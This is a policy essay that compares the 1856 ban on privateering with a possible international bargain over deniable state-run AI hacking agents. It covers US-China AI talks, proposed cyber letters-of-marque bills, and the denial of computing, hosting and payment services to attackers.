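In 1856 Britain gave up its old right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships in exchange for a ban on privateering, which suited rivals with weak navies. A similar bargain over deniable AI agents would need a powerful state that loses more from other countries' agents than it gains from its own. That state would also need something to offer countries that gain more than they lose. No government seems to have publicly proposed such a deal, so any account of who would accept it is partly guesswork.

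### Who would want a ban

Britain had the largest merchant fleet to protect and a navy that could do without privateers. The United States comes closest to that position today. Lohn suggests that hacking is cheap enough for a small, less advanced country to threaten a more advanced one, which has many digital targets. American critical infrastructure spans sixteen sectors, including water, transport and nuclear facilities, and state and local bodies run much of it. Lohn thinks these systems are too numerous and varied to defend them all well. The same was true of British merchant ships.

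The comparison is weaker on what states would give up under a ban. Britain renounced a weapon it hardly used, while intelligence services have only just started using AI agents. China appears to have used them in the GTG-1002 campaign, so American agencies are probably at least experimenting with them. Lohn also cites the idea that hacking is a "pressure release valve" because it lets rivals hurt each other without going to war. A government that believed this might prefer to tolerate deniable agents.

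A ban would most disadvantage states that have few other ways to hurt a stronger rival and few computers worth attacking in return. North Korea, which American officials accuse of stealing cryptocurrency to pay for weapons, is the obvious example.

In principle the two sides could still make a deal. Suppose a strong state loses $9 billion a year to other countries' deniable agents and gains $4 billion from its own. A ban that everyone obeyed would be worth $5 billion a year to it. A weaker state gains $3 billion and loses $1 billion, so the same ban would cost it $2 billion. The strong state could pay the weaker one $3 billion a year, and both would be better off.

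But the weaker state could take the money and keep running agents in secret, so nobody would pay much for its promise without a way to check it. A signatory of the Declaration of Paris could hardly have cheated this way, because letters of marque were public.

Computing power might be more useful to offer than money, since the seller can stop supplying it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China evidently wants the access, so the United States could trade it for something.

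But it would be a lot to give up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads the American side in talks with China, said on 20 November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, the United States would give up part of its defence in return for a promise it couldn't verify. Smaller offers might not interest Beijing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said in the same interview that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own.

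Britain's concession in 1856 went to neutrals in general, and it could have a modern equivalent. Attackers often work through computers in neutral countries. Strong states could promise to leave those computers alone, even when an enemy's agent was running on them, if the neutral countries helped shut the agent down. Small states might well like this. It would be a bigger sacrifice for strong states than sparing Russian hemp was for Britain, because an agent can move to a neutral computer in seconds and keep attacking from there.

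A weaker state could answer with Marcy's argument that the ban would disarm only countries without large permanent forces. It could also copy his counter-offer by agreeing to give up deniable agents if every government stopped breaking into civilian networks, with or without agents. The strong states would probably refuse, as Britain did, because they would have to give up much of their own spying.

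States seem less likely to refuse a ban on deniable AI agents openly, as Marcy refused the ban on privateering, than to accept it dishonestly. The United States could not have licensed hundreds of privateers secretly, so it had to defend its right to license them. A state with deniable agents has presumably already denied having them. It could sign the ban, collect whatever the strong states were offering and keep using its agents.

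### The spread of capable models

An American shipowner in 1856 needed guns and a larger crew to turn a merchant ship into a privateer, while a government that wants a deniable AI agent needs a capable model, which it can rent, download or build.

Most operators rent hosted models because those are the most capable and save them the trouble of running their own. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. If one person could do that, a small state's intelligence service could too.

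A company can refuse to rent out a model, or never offer it. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer can't take that copy back.

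How much this matters depends on how far downloadable models trail the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is eight months and a treaty takes two years to negotiate, about as long as passed between Clarendon's private proposals of early 1854 and the Declaration. By the time governments signed the treaty, a model as good as the best closed one at the start of the talks would have been available to anyone for sixteen months. The strong states would have better models and defences by then, so the weaker states would not have caught up, but they would have a weapon that had once been out of their reach.

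While only a few governments can run capable agents, those governments could therefore enforce a ban but have little reason to want one. Once models spread and many can run them, the richer states have more to fear and so more reason to want a ban, but it is much harder to enforce. This is an inference, and it assumes that wider access helps attackers at least as much as defenders. Lohn doubts that there is a single answer on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, since it will improve some parts of both attack and defence.

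Britain did not face this problem in the same form. The Americans already had a merchant fleet, but converting it into privateers took shipyards, sailors and friendly ports.

### What governments have promised

States have already made promises about private groups that attack on their behalf. In 2015 a United Nations (UN) group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts through computer networks. The group also recommended, as one of eleven voluntary norms, that states not knowingly let others use their territory for such acts. The General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by the group's report. In 2021 two more UN groups, one open to every member state, reaffirmed what the experts had agreed.

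These promises leave governments a good deal of room to use deniable agents. They cover only internationally wrongful acts, and international law does not clearly forbid espionage, so a government whose agent copies a foreign ministry's emails may not be breaking them. The promise about proxies covers people outside the government, so it doesn't apply to an intelligence service that runs its own agent. The promises also include no inspections or penalties, and the governments that made them have continued to accuse one another of sheltering hackers.

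After their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China said they would start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said its purpose was to agree on a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", TAG24 reported. This resembles the bargain of 1856 in that two strong states would co-operate to keep a weapon from others, although they would not give it up themselves.

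The two delegations met in the United States in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their exchanges as candid and constructive. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry confirmed both arrangements, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

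Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two sides had discussed topics including unruly agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups before the summit. The White House document did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would require its use. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, said that an agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. He said the channel could not work until both governments made their big AI companies report serious incidents at home.

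In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side warn the other promptly, and that he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The White House had said the next round of talks would be held by November. The two sides settled on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month.

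Trump and Xi met again before then, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI launch major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

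Even a strict version of the Shenzhen agreement would have allowed the GTG-1002 campaign, because humans made its main decisions. It was also espionage, which a government could easily argue is not a major military action.

The incident channel is aimed mainly at accidents and at attackers whom neither government wants to protect, and it could be very useful for both. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. But a government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack by its own agent as a company's accident. That is speculation, and a government that tried it would risk losing the other side's trust in every later warning.

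None of this amounts to a bargain over deniable agents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve given their current relationship. He argues that co-operation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Britain and France had been rivals too, but in 1856 they had just fought a war as allies. Trump has also said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

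### Officers and private hackers

Strong states might also give up private hackers because their own forces have become good enough to replace them, as navies eventually replaced privateers.

A government with a capable cyber force has similar reasons to keep its operations in-house. Its officers obey orders, do not sell what they steal and can be told which targets to avoid. AI agents may strengthen these reasons, because a small team of officers with a few hundred agents might be able to do work that once required hiring outsiders such as a criminal gang.

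But the officers would then run the agents themselves. Navies kept using converted merchant ships after privateering ended, and professional forces could likewise stop outsourcing cyberattacks but keep using deniable AI agents. Such agents might even become more common, because an intelligence service is better than a gang at hiding its involvement.

Governments had professional navies that could do privateers' work openly. A larger open cyber force would not replace deniable AI agents in the same way, because their main attraction is that nobody can prove who sent them.

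### Letters of marque for hackers

Some American politicians want to bring back private operators, although the United States has one of the world's most capable state cyber forces. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced H.R. 4988, which would let the government deputise licensed cyber operators, according to his office's press release, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025).

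The bill itself, U.S. Congress' *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* (2025), is less clear. It would authorise the president to commission "privately armed and equipped persons and entities" to seize people and property abroad in response to cybercrime. They could use "all means reasonably necessary", which presumably includes hacking, but the bill does not mention cyber operations. Its definition of a criminal enterprise includes a foreign government, so a letter of marque could authorise private Americans to seize another state's property.

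In *America Wants to Hack the Planet*, Uren (2025) predicted that the bill would not pass as written, though he liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances. A Senate bill followed in December. Its official title concerns aggression by cartels and does not mention cybercrime (Congress Docket, *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, 2025).

The clearest proposal came on 15 July 2026, when Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced matching bills, S. 5000 and H.R. 9697. Their *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would expressly license private offensive operations, including the use of malware. The president would choose the targets from foreign people, groups and entities that were listed in a public registry and that he held responsible for carrying out or sponsoring cyberattacks on Americans. In his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American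 Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, Lee called the idea "stealing from America's enemies at the direction of the President".

The bill borrows several controls from privateering. A licence-holder would have to post a bond, which he could lose for breaking the terms of the letter, and keep a log of his activities for at least five years. He could not knowingly attack Americans. If he recovered $10 million, the president could require up to $1.5 million of it to go to the government for future bounties. An informant without a letter could receive up to $500,000. One of the bill's purposes is to return stolen money to American victims, but it does not set their share.

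The bill leaves out the prize court. It provides no hearing to decide who owns the assets a hacker has seized, and it bars lawsuits over anything his letter of marque expressly authorises.

Suppose a gang rents space on a Swedish company's server, and an American licence-holder wipes the server under his letter of marque. The Swedish company loses its other customers' data and cannot sue him in an American court. It can only complain to its own government, which then has a quarrel with Washington. After 1815, by contrast, foreign owners recovered some of their property by suing the Baltimore privateers.

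The bill does not mention AI agents, but its wording would allow licence-holders to use them. They would have some reason to be careful, because the bill protects them from lawsuits only for acts that the letter expressly authorises. If an agent strayed onto a hospital's network, its owner could lose his bond and be sued.

These licensed hackers would not be deniable, but the bills are evidence against the idea that strong state forces make private ones unnecessary. The bills' sponsors think that there is more crime than the government can handle and that private operators would help. The evidence is weak, because a member of Congress can introduce a bill with little support and most bills never become law. Baillie Cochrane also wanted to bring back privateers while Britain had the strongest navy in the world, and the Commons voted him down by a large margin.

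If Congress passed the 2026 bill, American diplomats would find it harder to ask other countries to give up private hackers. Russia or China could issue its own letters of marque and call the targets criminals.

### Refusing computing, hosting and payment

Closed ports hurt privateers because a captain had to sell his prizes somewhere. AI agents likewise depend on a model, computers to run it on and servers to work from, and an operator who steals money has to convert it into a form he can spend. If companies refused to provide these services, they might have some of the same effect as neutral harbours that closed to privateers.

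Only the figures on what model companies can see have much direct support, from Chocron and colleagues. The rest of this comparison is inference.

| Service | What the provider can detect | Who would have to refuse | What a provider gains by not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted AI models | The account and the requests, but not the attack itself | A few companies for the best models, many more if a weaker model will do | Fees, and perhaps favour with a government |
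| Rented chips and servers for running a model | Heavy use, but often not its purpose | Cloud companies in every country with suitable chips | Large rental fees |
| Ordinary hosting | Suspicious traffic and victims' complaints | A very large number of small companies | Small fees from each customer |
| Payment | Transfers, usually after the theft | The main places that exchange cryptocurrency for cash | A cut of large thefts |

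AI agents are much harder to detect than privateers were in a harbour. Port officials could see a privateer arrive with a captured ship, but to a cloud company an agent looks like any other customer renting computers. Chocron and colleagues think that existing methods can trace an individual attack, because investigators can combine records from several companies. However, this takes too long to do for thousands of attacks. If a cloud company refuses service weeks later, that does little to stop an agent that needed the server for only an afternoon.

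The number of willing providers matters more for AI agents than the number of friendly ports did for privateers, because agents are less limited by distance. A distant port was of little use to a privateer, who might lose his prize on the way. An agent can use a model on the other side of the world almost as easily as one nearby, so a single willing provider may be enough.

That also makes it profitable for a company to sell to these operators when others refuse. Suppose ten companies offer equally good models, and operators of harmful agents spend $20 million a year, split evenly among them. Each company earns $2 million from this business, but if nine refuse it, the tenth can earn all $20 million. Merchants in the Caribbean faced the same temptation when they bought the Baltimore captains' prizes. The tenth company would at least be easy to identify, and other companies could block its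 traffic, though this would also block its honest customers.

The American rule of November 2026 shows that a government can deny companies computing power on a large scale. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes restrictions on Chinese companies as a group and closer scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The rule avoids the problem of detecting attackers by treating every Chinese company as a suspect. Its main purpose appears to be keeping the American lead in AI.

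Refusal on this scale may also become less effective over time. China is already trying to make its own chips, although Bessent thinks it is many years behind, and each new restriction gives it another reason to continue. If it succeeds, American companies will have much less to withhold. The Confederacy had no similar way to respond to closed British ports, because it could not build a port of its own in the Caribbean.

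Payment is the weakest point for agents that steal money. According to the findings in the 2026 marque bill, thieves can steal and launder digital money around the world within hours, so the exchanges would have to act quickly. Even a partial refusal to handle stolen money could reduce the profits that keep criminal gangs in business.

An intelligence agency that steals the plans of a new aircraft can read them without needing to sell them, and it pays its officers whether or not the operation succeeds. Refusing payment services would therefore hurt tolerated gangs much more than state intelligence agencies, just as closed ports hurt Davis's privateers more than his warships.

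Denying access to models and computing power would affect both, but only if governments also denied it to themselves. The United States and China have most of the leading AI companies, so together they could make it much harder for gangs and smaller states to rent a capable model. That would suit the two governments, and it fits what Bessent has said about keeping models away from non-state groups. Neither government has suggested that its companies should refuse to serve its own intelligence service.
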